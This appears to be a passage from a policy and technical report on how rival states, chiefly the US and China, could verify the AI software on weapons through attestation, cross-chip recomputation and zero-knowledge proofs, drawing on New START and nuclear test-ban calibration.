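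Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be feasible to transfer the power to approve software from the manufacturer to the inspector. That could suit the civilian data centres their report deals with, where thousands of chips run for months. It is a poor fit for a missile battery, because a rival that can approve the battery's software can also refuse to, perhaps in the week before a war. Baker and colleagues also mention disclosing chip designs in detail and checking the finished hardware against them, which would take years and expose much of what each country most wants to protect.

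The hardware has a mixed security record even when used between friendly parties. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing and root-of-trust technology.

National standards add a second difference, one that is easier to bridge than it looks.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | SHA-256 and SHA-384, in the federal standard FIPS 180-4 | SM3, in the national standard GB/T 32905 |
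| Signature | RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, in FIPS 186-5 | SM2, an elliptic-curve scheme, in GB/T 32918 |
| Encryption of data | AES, in FIPS 197 | SM4, in GB/T 32907 |
| Protected component | Trusted Platform Module (TPM), an industry design that became ISO/IEC 11889 | Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), in the cryptography industry standard GM/T 0012 |
| Signatures meant to resist quantum computers | ML-DSA, in FIPS 204 (2024) | An international call for new algorithms, opened in February 2025 |

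Anyone can program SM3 or SHA-256 from the published text, so an American inspector can compute an SM3 hash on an American laptop. If the ledger records both hashes for every file, a host could pass off one file as another only if the two files matched under both algorithms. The SM2 signature scheme adds a text string identifying the signer to the message before signing it, which the American schemes do not do, so the two sides would have to agree on that string or valid signatures would fail verification.

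The protected components have also become more alike. The early TPM specification fixed its algorithms as RSA and SHA-1, and China wrote the TCM specification around its own. TPM 2.0 lets the manufacturer choose, and its register of permitted algorithms includes SM2, SM3 and SM4. One chip can keep separate running values for SHA-256 and SM3. But a TPM passively records the hashes that other software sends to it, so the inspector has to trust the first piece of software that runs. Chinese standards also describe a "trusted platform control module", which starts before the main processor, measures the software itself and can block it. An inspector would have to know which design a machine used before judging how far to trust its measurements.

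The table probably understates the gap for weapons. China's Cryptography Law of 2019 reserves two classes of cryptography, "core" and "ordinary", for state secrets, and makes the algorithms themselves secret. The SM family belongs to a third class, for commercial use. The United States also keeps classified algorithms for some of its most sensitive systems. A real battery might therefore be unable to attest using its normal cryptography with a foreigner present. The agreement would have to specify a public algorithm just for the check, and each military would have to accept an extra component in its equipment.

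Both sides must still trust somebody's chip. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. An inspector could in principle ask the host to remove the battery's storage drive and hash it on separate equipment. But any machine that hashes the weights can also copy them, so the host would insist on a device that both sides had built or vetted. The inspector could avoid relying on the host's signature by running the model again on its own computer and comparing the outputs, though different chips may not give identical outputs.

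### When a signature has to last for decades

A treaty dispute can concern events from twenty years earlier. Three announcements in December 2026 made it harder to assume that a digital signature will stay convincing for that long.

After AI companies disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use, the US signals-intelligence agency, the NSA (2026), told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems on 2 December to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. A day later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but said there was "no immediate threat" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses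 while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies named no algorithm, said the US post-quantum standards were unaffected, and brought forward their own post-quantum switch to the first half of 2027.

The proposed remedy replaces the kind of cryptography that signatures use, which suggests that signatures are more exposed than hashes. Beyond that, specialists are guessing. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reads the NSA's list of algorithms to look for as a warning about 256-bit elliptic curves. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified larger curves. Many devices sign their attestations with a 256-bit curve. China's SM2 uses a different 256-bit curve, and it is unclear from the public statements whether any flaw would also affect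 it.

Suppose the battery signs an attestation in 2027 and somebody works out its key in 2040. From then on, a forger can produce attestations dated 2027 that look as valid as the real one. The host can also disown an embarrassing record by claiming that its rival forged it, and a genuine signature can no longer disprove that claim.

The shared ledger is harder to tamper with than the attestations because each government has held its own copy since the day of the exchange. A forger who breaks a key cannot change the other government's copy. The two governments could protect attestations in the same way, by giving each other a hash of each one when it is made. They could also re-sign the whole archive with a newer algorithm before the old one fails. Both measures take little effort, but they have to start before anyone doubts the signatures.

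Equipment is harder to fix than archives. Manufacturers often set a device's root of trust in the factory. The NSA warns that updating it may be difficult throughout the device's life and that owners may have to replace hardware, according to gHale (2026) in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Hurst notes that equipment in military command systems may have to run for decades. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order moved the federal deadline for completing the switch from 2035 to 2030. The US defence department plans a quantum-resistant root for its certificates in 2027, according to conference slides by Stern (2026). An inspector would therefore find both old and new roots of trust in one country's forces for several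 years.

The replacement may not last either. Anthropic published separate work that week on the mathematics behind two of the new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It found no practical break, but the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run, as Otto reports. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises making the ability to change algorithms part of the switch. For a shared check, this means a treaty that lets the parties replace an algorithm by a technical decision, without ratifying a new text. If China chooses its own post-quantum signatures, the parties will have to handle such replacements for two sets of algorithms on two timetables.

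### Thousands of copies, often out of contact

A missile battery is relatively easy to check because it stays in one area and has few computers. Drones and vehicles carry thousands of copies of the same model, and many spend weeks switched off in crates or cut off by jamming. Scher and Thiergart say it is difficult to monitor every running copy of a model. Their most promising solution is to stop the weights from leaving a closely watched data centre, but this cannot work for a drone that has to recognize targets without a radio link, because the drone must carry the weights on board.

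An inspector could instead check drones when they return to a depot. The check would cover only the latest start-up, but a start-up counter that can only go up gives some evidence about the time between visits. If a drone's counter read 118 at the last inspection and reads 131 now, its log should contain 13 new signed entries, each showing what the drone loaded. Any missing entry would need an explanation. This method cannot account for drones lost in combat or detect a second computer hidden in the airframe.

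Updates also reach a fleet's drones at different times, so the ledger has to list several permitted versions at once, each with its own test results.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on computing in data centres are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they rate verifiability as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort. Part of the reason is political, since militaries least want an outsider's equipment on their weapons. The rating for weapons concerns detailed regulation of how they behave. Confirming that a listed launcher runs a listed file is a smaller task, though it meets the same reluctance.

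### What New START could count

New START dealt with a similar record-keeping problem for hardware. Each side declared its missiles, launchers and heavy bombers, with their locations, in a database that the two countries exchanged twice a year. Each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, a string of letters and digits that the owner could not use again. The owner had to report most changes within five days and give at least 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory. Inspectors could visit a base, read the identifier on a missile and look it up in the database. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with non-deployed ones. The US State Department counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications by February 2023.

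The parts supported one another. When inspectors were notified that a missile had moved from one base to another, they knew what they should find at both. If they found a missile with an unlisted number, or two missiles with the same number, they had evidence of a violation and did not need to interpret it.

Declarations and notifications carry over to software with little change, but there would be many more of them. Under New START, the two sides together sent about 2,100 notifications a year, while a fleet of 10,000 drones with monthly updates would generate 120,000 a year. Computers can send and sort that many, but a person would have to investigate the mismatches.

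Unique identifiers work only partly for AI systems. A missile with a given number can be in only one place at a time, but a thousand computers can hold files with the same hash, and making another copy doesn't remove the file from any of them. A hash therefore identifies a design rather than a single copy. To count copies in service, the ledger has to link each hash to a numbered piece of hardware, such as the computer bolted into a particular launcher. The launcher can also be numbered, much as missiles were, and inspectors can count launchers.

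Inspections are less effective for AI software than for missiles. Under New START, once the inspectors had named a base, the host had one hour to stop moving the weapons there that were subject to inspection. That was short enough because nobody can quietly remove an intercontinental missile in an hour, but a technician could reload a launcher's software in less time. Inspectors would need either to give much less warning or to have a log that exposes late changes. Relying on a log again raises the question of who made the chip that keeps it.

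New START set out how to eliminate a missile or launcher, and the other side could examine the remains. Software has no equivalent procedure, because nobody can show that the last copy of a file is gone. If the parties ban a version of the battery's software, the host can prove at most that the listed launchers no longer run it.

The system also depended on both governments continuing to take part. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending treaty notifications, and the United States began withholding its own that June. Each side's database was accurate up to the last exchange and then grew less reliable every month. An old list of missiles was still useful for planning because missiles change slowly, but a ledger of software versions could be out of date within a week.

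## Repeating one country's AI computation on another country's hardware

An inspector who does not trust the signature from the host's chip can use recomputation, which means running the same model on the same input and comparing the result with the one the host reported. If the missile battery's software recommended target 7 from a particular radar picture, the registered weights should also recommend target 7 when given that picture. A host that had secretly installed a more aggressive model would eventually record a recommendation that the registered weights do not reproduce.

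The method needs no trusted chip inside the battery, which suits two countries that distrust each other's manufacturers. But an honest host can fail the test, because two fault-free machines can run the same model on the same input and produce different outputs.

### Why honest machines disagree

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, each addition gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, so the answer is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. In the toy application described earlier, which flags every score above 1, an officer whose machine added the small numbers first would see a flag,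 and an officer whose machine added from left to right would not.

A large model performs billions of these additions for every output, and the chip's design fixes part of their order. AI chips contain units that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how Nvidia's units do this by feeding them specially chosen numbers. The A100 adds 16 products in two stages. The newer H100 adds all 16 to the running total at once, keeping one more binary digit. In one of their examples, the chips compute 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001. The A100 returns 0.0020, which is right, and another Nvidia chip, the L40S, returns 0.

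Software determines the rest of the order. The manufacturer's library cuts a large multiplication into pieces and selects one of many routines to process them, depending on the chip and the size of the job. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues ran an automatic tuning program on three Nvidia chips in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). The program picked the same settings on all three chips for only three of nine typical multiplications. When they repeated the search on a single chip, the settings changed for one of the nine. Nvidia promises identical bits only on chips with the same architecture and number of cores, and not across versions of its toolkit, according to documentation cited in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

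A new version of Nvidia's CUDA software can change a model's computation substantially or not at all, so an inspector cannot tell from the version number how much difference to expect. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) compared a model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next, across several CUDA versions. The hidden states diverged by 1–5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1. On the A100, they were identical between 12.8 and 12.9 because that update did not change the relevant routines.

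Number formats set the size of each rounding error. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps roughly two to three decimal digits, so the three-digit example above is close to real practice. Newer chips also use eight-bit and four-bit formats, and Huawei has designed its own. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes Huawei's HiFloat8 format, which gives fewer digits to very large and very small numbers. A number between 1/8 and 16 gets three binary digits after the leading one, while a number between 256 and 65,536 gets one. The usual 8-bit format on Nvidia chips keeps three for all ordinary values up to its maximum of 448. Without rescaling, the number 300 becomes 256 in HiFloat8 and 288 in the Nvidia format.

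The four-bit number formats also differ. Huawei's HiFloat4 groups numbers in blocks of 64 to match the arithmetic units on Huawei's Ascend chips, while Nvidia's NVFP4 groups them in blocks of 16, according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026). A model compressed for one country's chips would need a second conversion to run natively on the other's.

The last source of disagreement is how busy the machine is. A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects which routine the library selects. Cankaya found that outputs often changed with the number of other requests in the batch, but never with their content. Cooper and colleagues saw up to 25% of outputs change on the same chip only because the software grouped the requests differently. This problem would affect a server shared by a whole command post, but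 not a battery computer that handles one radar picture at a time.

These errors are tiny, but language models amplify them. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every candidate before choosing. Sometimes the top two candidates are nearly tied, and a rounding error reverses their order. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two texts then diverge. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on sets of mathematics and science questions using A100, L40S and H100 chips, always choosing the top-scoring token. Depending on the model and the questions, 31–100% of the answers differed between at least two of the chips. In about 1% of choices, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart, and changing chips typically moved that gap by 0.06.

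One apparent hardware effect in those experiments was actually caused by the date in a model's standard prompt. Tests that ran past midnight received different inputs, and up to 37.6% of the answers diverged between chips that otherwise agreed. An inspector therefore needs the exact input, including any lines that the software adds automatically.

### Accepting a near match

If machines running the same computation correctly give slightly different results, the inspector can measure the difference and decide how much to allow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-tested method of this kind. The paper cites an experiment in which the same large model, run 1,000 times on the same input, produced 80 different answers, so comparing the texts word for word did not work.

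Their method exploits the way language models use chance. A model usually adds some randomness when it chooses a token, and the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the host records its seed, the inspector can generate the same random numbers, and only rounding is left to cause differences. For each token the inspector computes

score = [ℓ(v) + T × g(v)] − [ℓ(h) + T × g(h)]

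Here h is the token the host reported and v is the token the inspector's machine chooses. For each token, ℓ is the model's own score and g is the shared random number. T is the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice. If h and v are the same token, the score is zero.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the inspector's machine gives "truck" 5.00 with a random number of −0.20, for a total of 4.80. "Tank" gets 4.60 and 0.19, for a total of 4.79. If the host reported "tank", the score is the difference between the two totals, 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the host reported "bus", with a total of 3.10, the score is 1.70, which is very hard to explain by rounding. A single token is weak evidence, so the inspector averages the scores of many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest. Feeding in the finished text all at once is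 typically three to five times faster than generating it again token by token.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models on A100 and H200 chips and collected about a million tokens from each of nine set-ups per model. More than 98% of tokens matched between host and inspector. When the host secretly compressed the model's weights to four bits each, 300 tokens were enough to separate its outputs from those of an honest host almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork). Detecting compression of only the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

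Detection can depend on which honest runs the inspector uses for comparison. If the host may use several kinds of chip, the inspector has to pool honest outputs from all of them, which widens the range of innocent variation. Pooling made almost no difference for two of the models. For the third, Qwen3-30B-A3B, pooling the A100 and H200 results hid two small changes, a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 and a fault that chose 1% of tokens by a coin toss between the two most likely. When host and inspector both used H200s, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect both changes. Giving more weight to rare, large discrepancies also restored detection in the pooled case, so the loss was partly due to the statistical method.

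Still, 1% of a 300-token recommendation is three tokens, and one of them could be the number of the target. The A100 and H200 also come from the same manufacturer and ran the same serving software in the pooled test. Karvonen and colleagues had left out one honest set-up that used different software, because it varied as much as a model with compressed working memory. A pool that included Huawei chips would probably have even wider variation, so more tampering could go undetected.

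In a second version of the method, the host can narrow the range by also saving a short fingerprint of the model's hidden states with each token. Detecting with near-certainty that Qwen3-30B-A3B's working memory had been compressed took 0.28 bytes of fingerprint per token when both sides used H200s, and 7.25 bytes, about 26 times as much, when the host used an A100. The seed is still necessary because a fingerprint shows that the registered model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text.

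All these experiments involved changes that affect outputs generally. A hidden rule that acted only when a certain call sign appeared would leave every other output unchanged, so an inspector who sampled ordinary traffic would not detect it.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets a tolerance for each step of the calculation instead of for the final text. When an inspector's result is out of tolerance, the host divides the calculation into parts and publishes hashes of each part's inputs and outputs. The inspector identifies the first part that is out of tolerance, and the host divides that part again. With 1,000 steps and ten parts per round, three rounds narrow the dispute to one step, such as a matrix multiplication.

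This is appealing for two rivals because engineers from both countries could recalculate one multiplication on almost any computer. The bookkeeping added 0.3% to the running time of an 8-billion-weight model. The last step can be judged in two ways. The first accepts differences up to the worst rounding error that the arithmetic permits. This limit is certain but loose, and up to 2.4% of the attacks that Yao and colleagues designed passed it. The second uses errors measured beforehand on four Nvidia chips. It is 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models and stopped every attack, but it needs a vote by a committee with an honest majority. Two governments cannot form a majority against each other, so third countries would have to hold the deciding votes. The scheme also assumes that the weights are public. If the model were secret, checking even the single disputed step would expose some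 of its weights.

### Reproducing every bit

Tolerating differences in output gives the host some room to cheat, but Cankaya argues that the inspector need not tolerate any. In Cankaya's view, the variation between machines is almost never random. It results from details of the hardware and software, and an inspector who knows those details can reproduce the host's output bit for bit.

The experiments support this for Nvidia chips. Seven products each ran the same model ten times, and each product's hidden states were identical in all ten runs. Cards of the same type rented from different companies matched, and the H100 matched the H200, which has the same arithmetic units. Chips of different designs gave different results, even within one generation, as with the A100 and the A40. The only real randomness came from a few routines in which parallel parts of the chip add to a total in whatever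 order they finish. Cankaya traced these routines to software for compressed models, and a host could avoid them by selecting another routine.

Cankaya then wrote an emulator that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, so the inspector does not need the host's hardware. For some functions, this meant recording an Nvidia chip's output for every possible 32-bit input in a four-gigabyte table. For one type of layer, the emulator exactly reproduced the results of the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the more complicated attention layers, a test of 71 million intermediate values on the A100 found no differences. However, Cankaya ran a complete model through the emulator only for short inputs on the A100, and on very short inputs the H100 sometimes uses proprietary routines that the emulator does not match.

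With the emulator, a Chinese inspector could examine an American system without buying or trusting Nvidia's AI chips. The emulator is slow, but the inspector can check a sample, and Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of server processors could do this even for a large commercial service. Requiring an exact match also exposes changes that a tolerance would hide, such as the host secretly adding work to a batch, which would usually change the rounding. When Cankaya instead replayed A100 outputs on an H100, the difference between the chips hid any change in batch size, but a change of compression method still stood out by a factor of more than 20.

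However, repeating a computation exactly depends on what is disclosed about it. The first five rows of the table list Cankaya's conditions. The last row lists the input and the settings that control randomness, which any recomputation needs. The other two columns are a judgement about how a military would see each item.

| What the inspector needs | What it could reveal | Would a rival disclose it? |
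|---|---|---|
| Exact chip product | The supplier and the computing power of each unit | Probably, for a declared system |
| Exact weights, in the compressed form in use | The model itself, which a rival could copy or search for inputs that fool it | Not to the rival's staff |
| How the work divides among chips | How many chips a unit has | Probably |
| Versions of all software, and any custom routines | Known flaws that an attacker could use | Reluctantly, and after a delay |
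| Batch size at every step | How busy a command post was | Perhaps, long after the event |
| The input, with seed and temperature | What the host's sensors detected | For staged tests, but rarely for operations |

The main obstacle is that the weights and inputs are secret. Baker and colleagues propose re-running work on small computing clusters that both parties can physically secure, so that each side can load its secrets onto a machine without showing them to the other's officials. They list building such clusters among the unsolved engineering tasks. An openly published model's weights would not be secret, but a military that had retrained the model would have new weights to protect. For the battery, a host would probably accept at most a rerun of staged radar pictures on a jointly guarded machine, with the chip and software versions used that day.

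Badash and colleagues offer a way to extend exact matching to chips whose makers do not cooperate. They learned how Nvidia chips behave from test inputs alone, and their simulator reproduced 100,000 random block multiplications without an error. The inspector only has to know which Nvidia chip the host used. An American laboratory with an Ascend chip could try the same tests without Huawei's help, but Badash and colleagues leave other manufacturers, and whole models, to future work.

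A simpler answer is to require the same chip on both sides. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that fixes the chip type and every software version, and uses routines that always add numbers in the same order. Across 10,000 runs on two separate H100 machines, all the outputs matched bit for bit. No outputs matched between an A100 and an H100. On identical hardware, the fixed-order routines kept 95–98% of normal speed. The team traced early mismatches to faulty memory, which suggests that an inspector should rule out broken equipment before alleging fraud.

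Two rival militaries could follow this rule on a test machine but could hardly do so in the field. The H200 is available to China under licence, so both sides could in principle run their models on one. But a Chinese weapon that uses Huawei chips would compute with different routines, and perhaps in a different number format, so the test would show only what the model files do on an American chip.

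Cooper and colleagues come closest to a method for mixed hardware. They rewrote a model's main multiplications to use only basic operations whose results an international standard specifies to the last bit, and they fixed the order of the additions. The multiplications then matched exactly on all three Nvidia chips they tested. When they ran the whole model, one answer still differed in one of twelve tests, because of a routine they had not rewritten. In principle the approach works on any chip that follows the standard correctly, but it does not use the fast units that are the main reason to buy AI chips. They call matching across manufacturers an open problem.

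### What is known about Nvidia and Huawei

No one appears to have published an experiment in which one side ran a language model on Nvidia chips and the other verified the output on Huawei chips, or the reverse. The nearest evidence comes from software testing. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 artificial models by splicing together parts of about 4,000 real ones. They ran each model with the same random inputs on an Nvidia H200, a Huawei Ascend 910B and chips from AMD, Intel and Apple. They counted two outputs as equal if they agreed to within roughly 0.0005, plus a small allowance for large values.

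Of the 87,840 models that ran on every chip, 5.1% gave a different result on the Huawei chip than on the Nvidia one. The figure was 0.2% for AMD and 0.4% for Intel. More than a tenth of the models tested failed to run on the Huawei chip because it lacked an operation they needed. Its hardware supported 407 operations, compared with 488 for Nvidia's. For some operations, Huawei's software silently converted high-precision numbers to lower precision.

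The 5.1% figure is a poor guide to how a real military model would behave. Many of the discrepancies came from errors, and the team identified 13 faulty operations on the Huawei platform. Most of those operations are used in training, which an inspector of a finished weapon would not repeat, and Huawei may have corrected some since. A real model would also use a few well-tested operations many times over, unlike the spliced models in the test. But the figure could also understate mismatches, because agreement within a tolerance on a single pass does not mean the bits are identical, and a language model that writes hundreds of tokens has hundreds of chances to hit a near tie. The result still shows that an inspector could not treat every Nvidia–Huawei mismatch as rounding, because some would be software faults that neither government knew about.

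The software that runs the model also differs. DiFR relies on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Huawei's chips use a separate version that rewrites large parts of vLLM and supports only some of its features, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). Scientists who move work between Huawei and Nvidia chips do not usually require bit-identical results. *Ascend to Science* (2026) compares three generations of Huawei's Ascend chips with Nvidia's A800 and H800, and judges correctness by criteria suited to each application.

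Any tolerance in a US–China agreement would be a guess until somebody measures how much DiFR scores vary between the two countries' chips. Laboratories in both countries could do this by running the same public Qwen or DeepSeek model on both kinds of chip and publishing the range of scores, much as seismologists had to calibrate their instruments for test-ban treaties. The experiment would be cheap by military standards.

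### Whole numbers and zero-knowledge proofs

Adding whole numbers doesn't require the rounding that fractions do, so the total is the same in any order, provided it fits in the space allowed. For example, 1,000 + 4 + 4 is 1,008 whichever pair is added first. If the host converted its model so that every step used whole numbers and a fixed rounding rule, an Ascend chip, an H200 and a laptop should all produce exactly the same result.

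Storing the weights as whole numbers is not enough, because software can turn them back into fractions before adding. This happened in the model whose random results Cankaya traced, which had four-bit whole-number weights. The entire calculation has to use whole numbers, and converting it produces a new model that may answer differently from the original. The host would have to field that version, and the inspectors would have to test it. This is a reasonable demand for new equipment, but a military would be reluctant to convert a system it already trusts.

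Whole-number arithmetic also allows zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The host publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights turn this input into this output. The inspector checks the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. The check uses only exact arithmetic, so it gives the same answer on a Chinese or an American computer.

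The obstacle has been the time needed to produce a proof. Karvonen and colleagues dismissed the approach based on older systems. One of these, zkLLM from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, after 986 seconds of preparation. Newer systems are far faster. *Sable* (2026) compares them by proving time per weight and token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The fourth column of the table applies those rates to the battery's 70 billion weights and a text of 1,000 tokens, assuming that proving time is proportional to both.

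| System | What it proved | Picoseconds per weight and token | Battery's model, 1,000 tokens | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B on an A100 | 30.2 | 35 minutes | Yes |
| *Sable* (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B on a newer chip | 0.48–0.75 | 34–53 seconds | Not yet |
| FlashProve (2026) | A much larger model on an H100 | 0.56 | 39 seconds | Yes |

Proving has become roughly 50 times faster in two years, though part of the gain comes from better chips and the systems do not prove quite the same thing. FlashProve's model uses only some of its weights for each token, and the rate counts only those. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey of published systems, puts proving time at about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Where developers reported a comparison, proving took 10 to 1,000 times as long as running the model. Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds.

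These speeds need data-centre hardware. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), an ordinary processor took 104 seconds to prove a 16-token run of the smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 526 seconds for a larger version. Evidence for the biggest models is also limited. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports proofs for a 70-billion-weight model, but they cover only a sample of its layers and come from a single run. However, a host could generate its proofs afterwards in a data centre, since treaty inspectors can wait an hour for an answer.

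Verification can be much faster if the host can reveal some of the model's weights. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to all the intermediate values of a run in about six milliseconds, then opens a few that the inspector picks. In the paper's tests, zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same 7-billion-weight model. But the faster scheme rests on weaker assumptions, and the opened values have to include some of the weights, so it suits a company with a public model better than an army with a secret one.

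The proofs in *Seal, Then Sample* depend on an elliptic curve of about 254 bits, close to the size that at least one cryptographer considers suspect after the announcements of December 2026. If somebody broke the curve, a host could forge a proof for an output that its model never produced. Negotiators would do better to choose a system that relies only on hashes.

A proof covers only the committed weights and the stated input. If the battery runs an ordinary model on Ascend chips while the host proves statements about a whole-number copy in a data centre, the proof holds only for the copy. The inspector would still need evidence that the battery runs the same version and that the radar picture used as input was real.

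## How nuclear test and missile treaties made different national measurements comparable

An inspector comparing results from Huawei and Nvidia machines has no published figure for how much they may differ when nobody has cheated. American and Soviet seismologists lacked a similar figure in the 1970s, and the United States spent most of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of treaty violations over nuclear tests that were probably lawful. The two countries eventually calibrated their instruments together. Later agreements dealt with other differences in national equipment, such as missile recordings that foreigners could not decode and cameras of unequal sharpness.

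### Calibrating for different rock

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to a yield (energy released) of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side planned to check the other mainly with seismometers. Stations all over the world can detect an explosion of that size, so neither side could hide one, but it was difficult to work out the yield from the shaking.

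Seismologists first calculate a magnitude from the height of the earliest waves, averaged over many stations. They then use the formula

magnitude = a + b × log10(yield)

The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield. The American constants came from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification* that hot rock deep under both places absorbs much of the wave. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs far less, so the same bomb produced a larger reading there.

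The US government's constants were secret, but seismologists later published their own. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives a = 3.87 and b = 0.86 for Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.77 for the Kazakh site. The last column of the table shows what an analyst would conclude by applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet test.

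| True yield | Magnitude in Nevada | Magnitude in Kazakhstan | Soviet yield according to the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | 4.73 | 5.22 | 37 kilotons |
| 50 kilotons | 5.33 | 5.76 | 157 kilotons |
| 150 kilotons | 5.74 | 6.13 | 420 kilotons |

In the last row, the analyst subtracts 3.87 from 6.13 and divides by 0.86 to get 2.62. Ten to the power 2.62 is about 420, so a lawful Soviet test would appear to have a yield of about 420 kilotons, nearly three times the permitted yield, and even a 50-kiloton test would look like a violation.

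American specialists had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Even so, when the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above it. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously accepted that the formula needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. With the published constants, half the correction would still make a 150-kiloton Soviet test look like about 250 kilotons.

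From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above the limit, but random error would explain the excess.

Yield estimates also have random error, separate from the bias caused by the rock. In the 1970s, American specialists expected 95% of their readings of a 150-kiloton explosion to fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, an uncertainty of a "factor of two". Combining estimates from several types of wave can reduce this uncertainty. If n types each have an uncertainty factor K and their errors are independent, the combined factor is K^(1/√n). With K = 2, that gives 1.6 for two types and 1.5 for three. More measurements do not remove the bias. Only explosions of known yield at the same site can reveal it.

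Officials also told Congress that the uncertainty left the Soviets room to cheat, since a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the Soviets could not have counted on this, because a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or below and was just as likely to be measured above 600.

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismology with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration expected the estimate to be accurate within a factor of 1.3. But like seismology, CORRTEX needed calibration, because the conversion to yield depends on the type of rock and, near the treaty limit, an error of one metre in the distance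 between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

In May 1988 the two governments agreed to try the measurements at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Several dozen Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an American explosion on 17 August, and American specialists went to Kazakhstan for a Soviet one in September. At both sites the visitors could measure the shock wave in the ground close to the bomb. The two sides had also exchanged data on earlier tests that June, and the Soviet Union supplied the yields of five past explosions. The 1974 treaty had provided for this exchange, which had been on hold pending ratification.

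In Nevada, CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons for the American test, both over the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists had measured 140 kilotons using the distant stations that American officials had dismissed as unreliable. US officials said the test was clearly below the limit. They may well have been right, since a yield under 150 kilotons was within the stated error of both CORRTEX readings.

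*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimated the yield at 118 kilotons, using four stations within 750 kilometres. The estimate used a Nevada formula for waves that travel through the Earth's crust, which are probably less affected by the difference in the deeper rock. Outsiders could not compare the estimate with the official yield because the US government refused to release it, even though the Soviet Union had agreed.

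A new protocol gave each country the right to measure the other's tests on site if they were planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and the US Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September 1990. By then the US government had stopped alleging "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large.

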